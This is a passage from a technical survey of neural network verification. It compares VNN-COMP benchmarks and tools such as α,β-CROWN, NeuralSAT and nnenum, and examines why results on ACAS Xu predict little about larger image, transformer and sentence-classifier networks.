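Doubling the range in both directions doubles this gap. Wider ranges can also make more neurons unstable in the next layer, each of which adds its own gap. Tighter methods slow this process but don't stop it. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that exactly represents the first layer's possible values when the input set is an ellipsoid, but errors from earlier layers still carry into later ones.

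Recomputing the bounds after every split keeps them tighter, but whether this helps overall depends on the network. In the 2019 tests, the older solver Planet and a new method called reluBaB both split ReLUs and used the same linear approximation. They differed mainly in that reluBaB rebuilt the approximation for every new case. On a network with two hidden layers that predicts vehicle collisions, Planet was extremely fast and reluBaB was much slower than the rest. On ACAS Xu, with six layers, reluBaB did significantly better than Planet. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, but Bunel and colleagues found that rebuilding the approximation tightened the bounds more on the deeper network.

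BaBSR uses bounds that take less computation because full recomputation was considered infeasible for large convolutional networks. Careful bounding performed worse on the smallest network, better on ACAS Xu, and was too slow on the larger networks. A ranking based on ACAS Xu alone would therefore be misleading for both the smallest network and the larger ones.

### Layer types

Image classifiers and language models contain components that ACAS Xu lacks, and some of these are much harder to bound.

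Of these differences, convolutional layers cause verifiers the least trouble. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights as its neighbours. Its output is still a weighted sum, so bound propagation works as before. Memory use and splitting heuristics can still cause problems. The nnenum team spent part of its 2026 effort on reducing the memory convolutions use, and Bunel and colleagues found that splitting ReLUs in the layer with the fewest connections often barely improved the final bound.

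A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving y = x + g(x). Both terms depend on x, and a verifier that bounds them separately loses this relationship. If x lies between −1 and 1 and g(x) = −x/2, then y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 1.5. The verifier must also track several paths through the network. α,β-CROWN's competitors first faced residual networks in the 2021 competition, in a benchmark that left out pooling and normalisation layers for simplicity.

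Normalisation layers rescale values to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training, so it is linear and causes the verifier no difficulty. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, divides by the spread of the current values. This spread changes with the input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient of two varying quantities.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also use softmax attention. Their input is a list of items, such as words or patches of an image, and each item is a vector. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, attention computes a score for every pair of items i and j:

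S_ij = q_i · k_j.

The "query" q_i and the "key" k_j are both linear functions of the input. The softmax then turns the scores for item i into positive weights that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_i1) + … + exp(S_in)).

The output for item i is the sum of A_ij v_j over all j, where the "value" v_j is also a linear function of the input. Attention therefore multiplies input-dependent quantities twice, first queries by keys and then the weights A_ij by the values v_j.

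Such products are harder than ReLUs because no finite number of splits makes them linear. Suppose q = x and k = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. The product never exceeds 0.25, but separate ranges for q and k allow it to reach 1. Splitting the range of x into equal slices improves the bound only gradually:

| Slices | Upper bound on x(1 − x) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.3125 |

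The bound approaches 0.25 but never reaches it. A ReLU has a single bend, so one split there makes it exactly linear on each side.

The softmax adds another dependency, because its weights must add up to 1. With two items whose scores differ by at most 1, each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. If both values equal 1, the output is exactly 1, but a verifier that bounds the weights separately computes a range of 0.54 to 1.46.

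This means a verifier built around ReLU splitting is no longer guaranteed to finish. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same problem for the smooth activation functions tanh and sigmoid, where splitting tightens the bounds but doesn't make the method complete. Input splitting works with any activation function, but is inefficient when the network has many varying inputs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the competition's transformer benchmark, made the benchmark's transformers shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

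Which verifiers can compete also depends on the network's layer types. According to the teams' own descriptions in the 2026 report, all 13 entered ACAS Xu, but only eight entered the transformer benchmark. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compares five verifiers that run on ordinary processors. All five could handle ReLU networks, but only Marabou could handle max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small group, and only VeriNet could handle tanh.

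Some of these gaps are in the software rather than the method. *DNNV* (2021) presents a tool that converts networks and properties between formats. It reports that Planet could originally run on 5 of 19 benchmarks and nnenum on one. After conversion, Planet could run on 16 and nnenum on 13.

### Training method

The ACAS Xu designers trained their networks to reproduce a table, whereas many of the image networks in verification benchmarks have had extra training to make them robust or easier to verify. Adversarial training uses images altered to make the network misclassify them. Training with interval bounds includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight.

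Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If each of 20 layers shrinks changes by at least 10%, the output changes by at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the change in the input. If each layer magnifies changes by 10%, the change can grow almost sevenfold. One network can therefore be much harder to verify than another with the same layers and parameter count.

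Chiu and colleagues found that this affects comparisons between verifiers. They studied input changes limited in Euclidean distance. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, worked well on networks trained with a limited Lipschitz constant, where even crude bounds are informative. On five networks without that restriction, their method improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best existing methods. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Testing only on the restricted networks would have hidden much of this difference.

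Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues' report includes results from Konstantin Kaulen, who ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images. For one architecture trained and tested with pixel changes of up to 2/255, 658 images timed out. For the same architecture trained and tested at 8/255, only 134 did, even though each pixel could vary four times as much. But the share of unaltered images that the network classified correctly fell from 84% to 57%, and a misclassified image is trivial to settle because it is its own counterexample. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate still fell from 7.9% to 2.3%, so the stronger training does seem to have made verification easier.

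### Kind of property

Most image benchmarks cover tiny changes to one picture. With ε = 1/255, each pixel can vary over less than 1% of its full range. ACAS Xu properties describe whole situations, and property 7 covers the full range of every input.

A larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable. Chiu and colleagues note that the number of unstable neurons grows rapidly as the permitted change increases, and that the linear bounds also loosen. A single bounding pass is then less likely to succeed, and the verifier has to rely on splitting. With its ACAS Xu settings, α,β-CROWN skips the initial attempt at a proof without splitting. For a tiny change to an image, that first attempt may be enough, so a tool with fast bounds and a weak search can still do well.

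Finding counterexamples also differs. In network N₂,₇, violations of property 2 make up at least 2.35% of the input set, according to the estimate by Marzari and colleagues. The chance that 200 random inputs all miss them is

(1 − 0.0235)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9%.

A few lines of code would therefore almost certainly falsify this instance. Counterexamples for images can be too rare for random sampling to find, so tools typically follow the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to weaken the correct answer. SobolBox, which starts from systematic samples, can handle at most 21,201 varying inputs, which is plenty for ACAS Xu but too few for an image network with 150,528.

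Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, is further along this scale than ACAS Xu. A safety certificate has to hold in every state within the system's limits, so cersyve always requires a proof over the whole range. The team that proposed cersyve groups ACAS Xu with the image benchmarks because ACAS Xu's properties cover only part of the possible states. That is true of most of those properties, but not of property 7.

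### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which might seem to explain why large networks are so difficult to verify. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly; here the solution is a counterexample. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in NP. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt, no verifier can settle every ReLU instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

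This is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't identify the hard instances, and it doesn't imply that a larger network is harder than a smaller one. Troxell and colleagues describe a network that can be arbitrarily large and still easy in principle. For an input x that stays between α and β, its first layers compute

t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β).

Both ReLUs are inactive for every permitted x, so the result is always t. The layers that follow therefore receive a single fixed input, and running them once is enough to decide the instance, however many there are.

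Even a small network can be hard to verify if it has many inputs. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU encodes random 3-SAT formulas, the logic problems from Katz and colleagues' proof, in networks with at most 35,000 parameters. The encoding needs one input for each variable in the formula, and the benchmark uses up to 100. A network with five inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, could encode only five variables, and a computer can try all 32 combinations of true and false. The construction behind the worst-case result therefore doesn't produce hard problems at that size, although ACAS Xu's networks have enough neurons to be difficult in other ways.

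Bunel and colleagues conclude that, because verification is NP-complete, experiments are the only meaningful way to compare verifiers. The result then depends on which networks and properties the experimenters choose.

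## How large are the networks in VNN-COMP, and what has been proved about them?

The largest network in VNN-COMP is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN verified all 18 VGG-16 instances in the 2026 competition, so verifiers can prove some properties of large networks. But VGG-16 was designed in 2014, and a current language model such as Mistral Large 4 is 7,600 times as large.

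The competition added VGG-16 in 2022, and it was still the largest network in 2025 and 2026. Some older benchmarks have much smaller networks. Li and Nguyen's benchmark, which reuses four of these older benchmarks, has networks with 13,000 to 625,000 parameters. The 2022 competition also introduced residual networks for two harder image datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It had four CIFAR-100 networks, and the current version keeps two medium-sized ones. Later benchmarks, such as those for transformers, object detection and sentence classification, added new layer types and applications rather than larger networks.

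At least 1,658 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, or 49%, still use networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Only 0.5% use VGG-16.

### Sizes and results

The table combines the sizes listed by Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues with the 2026 results. The verified and falsified counts come from the tool that settled the most instances, except for the vision transformers, where they come from α,β-CROWN because the top score is doubtful.

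| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Track in 2025 / 2026 | Verified | Falsified | Instances | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | extended / regular | 18 | 0 | 18 | 100% |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | regular / regular | 8 | 12 | 21 | 95% |
| TLL Verify Bench (lattice networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | regular / regular | 20 | 12 | 32 | 100% |
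| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | regular / regular | 194 | 0 | 194 | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor images) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | regular / regular | 93 | 6 | 100 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | regular / regular | 127 | 33 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | regular / regular | 139 | 39 | 200 | 89% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | extended / extended | 0 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
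| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | extended / regular | 0 | 36 | 45 | 80% |
| YOLO (object detection) | unclear | 8,112 | extended / regular | 66 | 0 | 72 | 92% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended / regular | 123 | 0 | 200 | 62% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | regular / regular | 139 | 47 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,226 | 30 | regular / regular | 418 | 662 | 1,080 | 100% |
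| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | extended / regular | 68 | 12 | 80 | 100% |

Both reports list YOLO as having between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 varying inputs. These figures are almost identical to those for NN4Sys and are probably a copying error. The YOLO benchmark has only one network, so its parameter count can't be a range. That network takes 8,112 input values, from an image of 52 by 52 pixels with three colour channels.

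Counterexamples count as solutions, so a high share of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks are safe. Several tools solved all six instances for the Collins Aerospace network, which has more varying inputs than any other in the table, but every verdict was "falsified". On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no tool proved any property. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 and use a sign function, which jumps between values instead of changing gradually.

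### VGG-16

Each VGG-16 property is local robustness around one photograph. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, chose images from different categories and picked at random which pixels could vary. Some instances allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to change. The time limits total six hours and average 20 minutes per instance.

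The standard VGG-16 design shows why the single-pixel cases are manageable. The network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Each neuron in the first layer looks at a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel can influence at most nine positions. With 64 neurons at each position, that makes

9 × 64 = 576 neurons out of 3,211,264.

In the second layer, the pixel affects 25 positions, or 1,600 neurons. These two layers contain nearly half of the network's ReLUs, but only 2,176 of their 6.4 million neurons can change. The rest stay constant and need no splitting. The pixel's influence spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with a much smaller problem than you would expect from the network's size.

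A change to the whole image is harder because every neuron in the first layer can vary. How hard it is depends on the permitted change ε. A first-layer neuron adds up 27 inputs (nine pixels in three colours) with weights w₁ to w₂₇, so the width of its range before the ReLU is

2ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₂₇|).

If ε is small enough, most neurons stay stable even when all 150,528 inputs vary, so the number of varying inputs doesn't by itself determine how hard verification is.

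Parameter count is misleading for VGG-16 in another way. One fully connected layer near the end of the network has about 103 million weights (25,088 × 4,096), three quarters of the total, but most of the ReLUs are in convolutional layers, where neurons share weights.

α,β-CROWN's 18 proofs are genuine results about a full-sized classifier, but they are local and don't show how often VGG-16 is robust on other images.

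### Residual networks

The CIFAR-100 benchmark contains two residual networks that sort small colour images into 100 classes. They have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and the larger one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. α,β-CROWN verified 127 of the 200 instances and falsified 33. The TinyImageNet benchmark uses a similar network with 200 classes. Vibecheck had the best result on that benchmark, solving 178 of 200 instances, one more than α,β-CROWN. Researchers at Stony Brook University created this new verifier in two months with an AI coding tool.

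These percentages depend on how the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, selected the images. For CIFAR-100, the team removed the easier images, which plain CROWN could verify, and kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. It filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. Without this filtering, the share solved on CIFAR-100 would be higher than 80%.

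Results from SuperSimple, the organisers' baseline tool, suggest that the filter worked. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, but it never splits the problem into subproblems. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN did, but proved no properties.

α,β-CROWN needed about one second for a typical counterexample and about 19 seconds for many of its proofs, well under the limit of 100 seconds. A longer limit might not settle many of the remaining 40 instances. If the verifier can't discard any cases, every further level of splitting doubles their number. Ten times as much time then pays for only

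log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

additional levels. Tighter bounds can help more, because they allow the verifier to discard cases earlier.

MetaRoom has larger networks than CIFAR-100, with up to 7.4 million parameters, yet the best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. The classifier must still recognise the same object when a camera in a room moves or turns by an extremely small amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The proofs cover all the images such a movement can produce, but a robot's camera moves much further in normal use.

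The benchmark also simplifies the camera's movement. A camera that moves along a line has one degree of freedom, but each instance lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently within their own ranges. These ranges allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. A proof still holds for the real images, but a counterexample may not correspond to any of them.

### Transformers and object detectors

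The ViT benchmark comes closest to current AI architectures, but its networks are tiny. The benchmark contains one transformer with two layers and one with three, each with three attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention computation within a layer. The two-layer network cuts a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the three-layer network cuts it into 16 patches of 8 by 8.

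Attention computes a score for every pair of patches in every head and layer. Leaving out the extra item that many transformers add for classification, the numbers of scores are

two-layer network: 2 × 3 × 4² = 96

three-layer network: 3 × 3 × 16² = 2,304

ViT-Base, a standard size: 12 × 12 × 196² ≈ 5.5 million.

A verifier has to bound the products and the softmax behind all these scores, so verifying the small networks avoids most of the work that a standard transformer would require. The small networks are also not very accurate, classifying 59.8% and 62.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, although the dataset has only ten classes.

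α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 ViT instances. Each proof establishes local robustness at one image, with ε = 1/255. The other 77 instances remained undecided after 100 seconds each. As with CIFAR-100, the team had removed images that a simple bounding method could easily verify.

Another verifier, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 instances as verified and received the full score. This result deserves little trust. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed the images for which it found counterexamples, so a program that always output "verified" would probably have scored just as well. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks.

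The YOLO benchmark reduces an object detector in a similar way. YOLOv2, the original model, normally takes images of 416 by 416 pixels. The benchmark version takes images with a 64th as many pixels, and a much smaller network replaces the part that extracts features from the image. It still has a large output: for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, the network proposes five boxes that might contain an object, which makes

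13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes

and 21,125 output values.

The property requires that, for every permitted small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances, so in those 66 no such change can make the detector miss the object completely. But the property allows the other boxes to report objects that aren't there, which could also be dangerous in a car.

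### A classifier for sentences

safeNLP is the benchmark most closely related to chatbots. It has two classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. Each has 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs:

30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 2 + 2 = 4,226 parameters.

Each input is a sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that the language model Sentence-BERT computes for it. To create an instance, the benchmark's proposers generate variants of one sentence with the same meaning, for example by changing letters or words, or by asking a language model to rephrase it. They then find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The property holds if the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in this box.

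α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 verified and 662 falsified. A verified instance covers every variant used to build the box, as well as any other sentence whose embedding falls inside it. But nothing guarantees that a new way of phrasing the question will end up in the box.

The 662 falsified instances show that the classifier isn't correct throughout the box, but a user may not be able to type anything it would misclassify, because most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence.

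### Large networks with few inputs

The image generators in the cGAN benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. They produce pictures of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance d. The other four inputs, z, control the surroundings. A second network, called the discriminator, looks at the picture and estimates the distance. If G is the generator and D is the discriminator's estimate, the property is

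for every d within r of d₀ and every permitted z: |D(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ r′,

where r′ is slightly larger than r.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances. The property held in eight of them and failed in 12, so the benchmark is nearly solved but the networks often violate their specification. A proof also covers only the agreement between the two networks. If the generator draws a vehicle at 20 metres when the request was for 30, and the discriminator estimates 30, the property still holds.

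The networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 instances. Most of these parameters are zeros. The original networks consist of separate parallel paths, but many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark's proposer combined the paths into large layers and gave the missing connections zero weights. In a layer that combines 64 equally large paths, at most one weight in 64 is nonzero.

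Some NN4Sys networks predict where a database stores a given record. The original design used a tree of small networks, in which one network's prediction determined which network ran next. Verifiers had trouble with switching between networks, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network instead. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 instances.

### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

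The time a verifier needs is roughly

number of cases × time per case.

A larger network mainly increases the time per case, while more varying inputs, more unstable neurons and a narrower margin increase the number of cases. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. If the time per case grew in proportion, this would cost as much as 13 or 14 extra levels of splitting, since

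2¹³ = 8,192 and 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

A hard instance on a small network can easily require more than that.

PyRAT's results show that parameter count can matter little to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT verified 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances. On LSNC-ReLU, where the report lists only 275 parameters, it found eight counterexamples but none of the 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found. In LSNC-ReLU, the verifier must determine whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a whole region of states. Such a property can hold by a margin too small for rough bounds to prove it.

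The number of varying inputs explains more. α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 of the 3,373 regular instances correctly. They were distributed as follows:

| Benchmark | Instances not settled |
|---|---|
| ViT | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 |
| CORA (image classification, about 30 seconds per instance) | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classification) | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 9 |
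| YOLO | 6 |
| Four other benchmarks | 1 each |

All of these instances except three of the single failures involve image classifiers or detectors with at least 784 varying inputs. By contrast, α,β-CROWN missed only one instance in cGAN, TLL Verify Bench and NN4Sys, the three benchmarks with tens of millions of parameters and relatively few inputs.

Part of this pattern comes from the selection of instances. The proposers of several image benchmarks removed the easy cases, and Challenging Certified Training deliberately includes some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The percentages therefore can't show exactly how much harder one type of network is than another. But the ViT results show that the best verifier can fail within the time limit on a network with 76,000 parameters or fewer, and the VGG-16 results show that a proof is possible for a network with 138 million.

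LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller for aircraft on a taxiway, can be compared more closely with ViT. The reports list vision-transformer layers among its components, and its networks have 203,000 parameters, nearly three times as many as the larger ViT network. However, only four inputs vary, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. The small number of inputs may not be the only reason they succeeded, since the properties also differ from ViT's. Still, transformer layers alone evidently don't make a network impossible to verify.

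### Language models outside the competition

Some researchers have tried similar methods on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters and two transformer layers, and on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. GPT-2 is almost as large as VGG-16 and more than 1,600 times the size of the largest network in the ViT benchmark.

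The method computes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. It uses this to estimate the set of outputs that the model can produce when the inputs vary. For GPT-2, the aim is to show that the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same. The model scores 50,257 possible tokens, and each input token is a vector of 768 numbers. For a text of only eight tokens, the full Jacobian would have

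50,257 × 8 × 768 ≈ 309 million entries,

and the paper describes computing it for all the output scores as intractable.

The resulting certificates are weaker than the proofs in VNN-COMP, because a Jacobian gives a function's slope at only one point and the slope can change nearby. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² at x = 0.1 is 0.2. If x increases by 0.1, the estimate from the slope is a rise of 0.02, but f rises by 0.03. If x increases by 0.2, the estimate is 0.04, but f rises by 0.08. A safety multiplier of 1.5 is enough in the first case but not in the second.

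The paper's method also relies on a safety multiplier, which the researchers checked by searching for violations. With a multiplier of 2.0, the search contradicted no certificates in 300 tests on BERT-tiny and 150 on GPT-2. But for changes of up to 0.002, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the share of inputs that received a certificate from 54% to 40%.

Zero errors in 450 tests is encouraging, but it isn't a proof of soundness. The tests came from 150 different inputs, each at three sizes of change. If those inputs were a random sample and the search never missed a violation, the error rate could still be as high as about 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. The search could also miss violations. For BERT-tiny it used 2,000 random samples and a limited number of gradient-based attacks. If violations filled 0.1% of the input set, the random samples would miss them all with probability

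(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

Like the safeNLP tests, the BERT-tiny tests vary the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not the text itself. In both, a certificate covers a small region around one sentence's representation, and a rephrased sentence may fall outside that region.

### Could verification reach frontier models?

Researchers disagree about how far formal guarantees can go for the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for building systems around three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification within that model. This is much more ambitious than local robustness, because the guarantee concerns the AI's effects on the world.

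VNN-COMP results give some reason for optimism, because verifiers can handle networks with over 100 million parameters when the property is narrow enough, and designers can train or restructure networks to make verification easier. The publications that the NeuralSAT team lists in the 2026 report include work on verifying a network in parts and on bounds for large GPT models. Verifying in parts could reduce memory use, because the verifier would prove a guarantee about one block of layers and then use it as an assumption for the next. But a loose guarantee for one block becomes a large input set for the next, which makes verification harder.

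Another possibility is to leave the large model unverified and screen its inputs with a smaller, verified classifier, as the safeNLP proposers suggest. The safeNLP networks are already small enough for this, since tools can settle every instance within 20 seconds. But the guarantee would cover only the classifier's decisions, and only for inputs inside the verified boxes.

Andrew Dickson (2024) is more sceptical in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that people and the physical world are too complex to model accurately enough for strong safety guarantees. Faster verifiers wouldn't solve this. A proof that a language model never helps someone cause harm would first require a precise definition of harmful help, and VNN-COMP has no such property.

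The range of possible inputs is another obstacle. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of different texts that are just eight tokens long is

50,257⁸ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷.

A proof of local robustness covers a small region around one input at a time. A useful guarantee for a chatbot would have to cover a vast number of very different texts at once, as ACAS Xu's property 7 covers every combination of the network's five inputs. Neither VNN-COMP nor the GPT-2 experiment includes an attempt at such a broad proof for a language model.

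## Do results on ACAS Xu predict results on larger networks?

Results on ACAS Xu only weakly predict results on larger networks. The benchmark can still help identify a weak verifier, but it no longer separates the good ones. In the 2025 competition, five verifiers solved at least 98% of the ACAS Xu instances. Four of them also entered the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where they solved between 5% and 64.5%.

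### ACAS Xu in 2025

The table shows the results that Kaulen and colleagues report. The times appear to include each tool's start-up.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Wrong | Share solved | Start-up (seconds) | Usual time for a "verified" verdict (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 6–9 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% | 5.9 | 18–20 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% | 0.9 | 1–3 |
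| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 0 | 99.5% | 6.0 | 6–76 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 0 | 98.4% | 10.9 | 12–20 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 1 | 86.6% | 2.7 | 3 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 0 | 59.1% | 14.2 | 17–118 |

The organisers set a limit of 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 would fit into six hours. The best tools rarely came close. α,β-CROWN typically spent six seconds starting up and about two solving the problem. The exceptions include one counterexample that took NeuralSAT 114 seconds and one proof that took PyRAT 110.

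The competition report identifies instances only by number, but the known verdicts suggest that the numbers follow the order of the properties and networks. If so, nnenum proved property 6 in under five seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex in 2017. Property 7, which Reluplex never finished, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample almost as soon as it had started up. Earlier results disagreed about property 2. The three tools with perfect scores all verified it for N₃,₃, N₄,₂ and N₅,₃, which supports the later proofs for the first two and suggests that Reluplex was wrong about at least two networks.

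The top five tools are so close on this benchmark that it has almost no effect on their ranking. PyRAT lost half a point for the one instance it missed and CORA lost 1.6 points for its three, in a track where the winner scored 1,567 points.

The two weakest results are more informative. NNV settled none of the first 45 instances, which are probably those for property 1. These cover a large range of inputs, and the other tools took longer on them than on most of the rest. SobolBox's wrong verdict was "verified", given because its search missed a violation that NeuralSAT took 96 seconds to find. ACAS Xu can therefore reveal that a verifier can't handle large input sets or that it treats a failed search as a proof.

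### The same tools on image networks

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks, and the ViT benchmark uses small vision transformers. The table gives the share of instances each tool solved in 2025. A dash means the tool has no result.

| Tool | ACAS Xu | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 64.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 100% | 56.0% | 76.5% | 33.5% |
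| nnenum | 100% | – | – | – |
| PyRAT | 99.5% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 41.5% |
| CORA | 98.4% | 5.0% | 2.5% | – |
| SobolBox | 86.6% | – | – | – |
| NNV | 59.1% | 95.0% (partly wrong) | 0.5% | – |

NNV's result on CIFAR-100 is unreliable. It reported 190 of the 200 instances as verified, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's 190 verifications were wrong.

Four tools did well on ACAS Xu and also entered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, apart from a tie for first place on ACAS Xu. But the gaps between them on ACAS Xu don't predict the gaps on the larger networks. CORA was three instances behind α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, 119 behind on CIFAR-100 and 170 behind on TinyImageNet. Because the order on ACAS Xu rests on three instances, it could easily have come out differently. The order also changes on ViT, where PyRAT finishes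 ahead of NeuralSAT.

### Why the results diverge

CORA did badly on both residual-network benchmarks. It found 10 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 5 on TinyImageNet, but proved no properties on either. This is partly because CORA splits inputs as well as neurons, and splitting inputs helps little when thousands of pixels vary.

The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, though. CORA solved 97% of MetaRoom, where 5,376 inputs vary. On its own team's benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, it proved 19 properties, close to α,β-CROWN's 22. The networks in MetaRoom have four or six convolutional layers, while those in CIFAR-100 have 17 or 19, so the error in CORA's zonotopes accumulates over many more layers. The proposers of CIFAR-100 also removed the easy instances. Because CORA's bounds are fairly loose, it had to rely on splitting for the harder ones, and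 that evidently wasn't enough.

PyRAT found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN on both CIFAR-100 (25 against 29) and TinyImageNet (35 against 38), but it found many fewer proofs (61 against 100, and 68 against 137). PyRAT can split ReLUs on a graphics processor, but its team chose the competition machine without one. Slower bounding means it can examine fewer cases within the 100-second limit, which may account for some of the missing proofs. ACAS Xu needs so little computation that the lack of a graphics processor hardly mattered there.

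α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both combine fast bounds on graphics processors with ReLU splitting, which suits the residual networks. ViT also needs bounds for softmax and for products of varying quantities. The α,β-CROWN team had developed a branch-and-bound method for such operations and built the benchmark from that work. NeuralSAT's clause learning records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which is probably less useful when much of the error comes from attention.

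### Weak performance and missing results

nnenum has no result on the three image benchmarks because its team didn't enter them. Its method is designed for ReLU networks, so ViT's softmax was out of reach, but its absence from the other two benchmarks doesn't show how it would have done.

nnenum had a perfect score on ACAS Xu, but this did not predict its weakness at finding counterexamples in image networks. On VGG-16, a much larger network, it solved 15 of 18 instances in 2025, one more than PyRAT. On the CORA team's image classifiers it found 19 proofs, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only four counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 131. It had found all 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, where violations are usually easier to find.

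The competition's total score doesn't distinguish a tool that fails on a benchmark from one that stays away, since both get zero. Dividing each total by the number of regular benchmarks the tool entered gives

nnenum: 740.3 / 11 ≈ 67

NNV: 796.4 / 15 ≈ 53.

NNV finished ahead of nnenum overall, but its average score on the benchmarks it entered was lower. This average is also biased, because teams tend to enter benchmarks that suit their tools.

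nnenum's ACAS Xu result doesn't even carry over to all small networks. On SAT ReLU, it solved 44% of the instances and proved only nine of the 50 true properties. PyRAT also proved nine. The networks consist of ordinary ReLUs and fully connected layers, as in ACAS Xu, but up to 100 inputs vary instead of five.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

In seven of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, at least three tools solved every instance.

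| Benchmark | Tools that solved everything | Varying inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 3 | 5 |
| cGAN | 3 | 5 |
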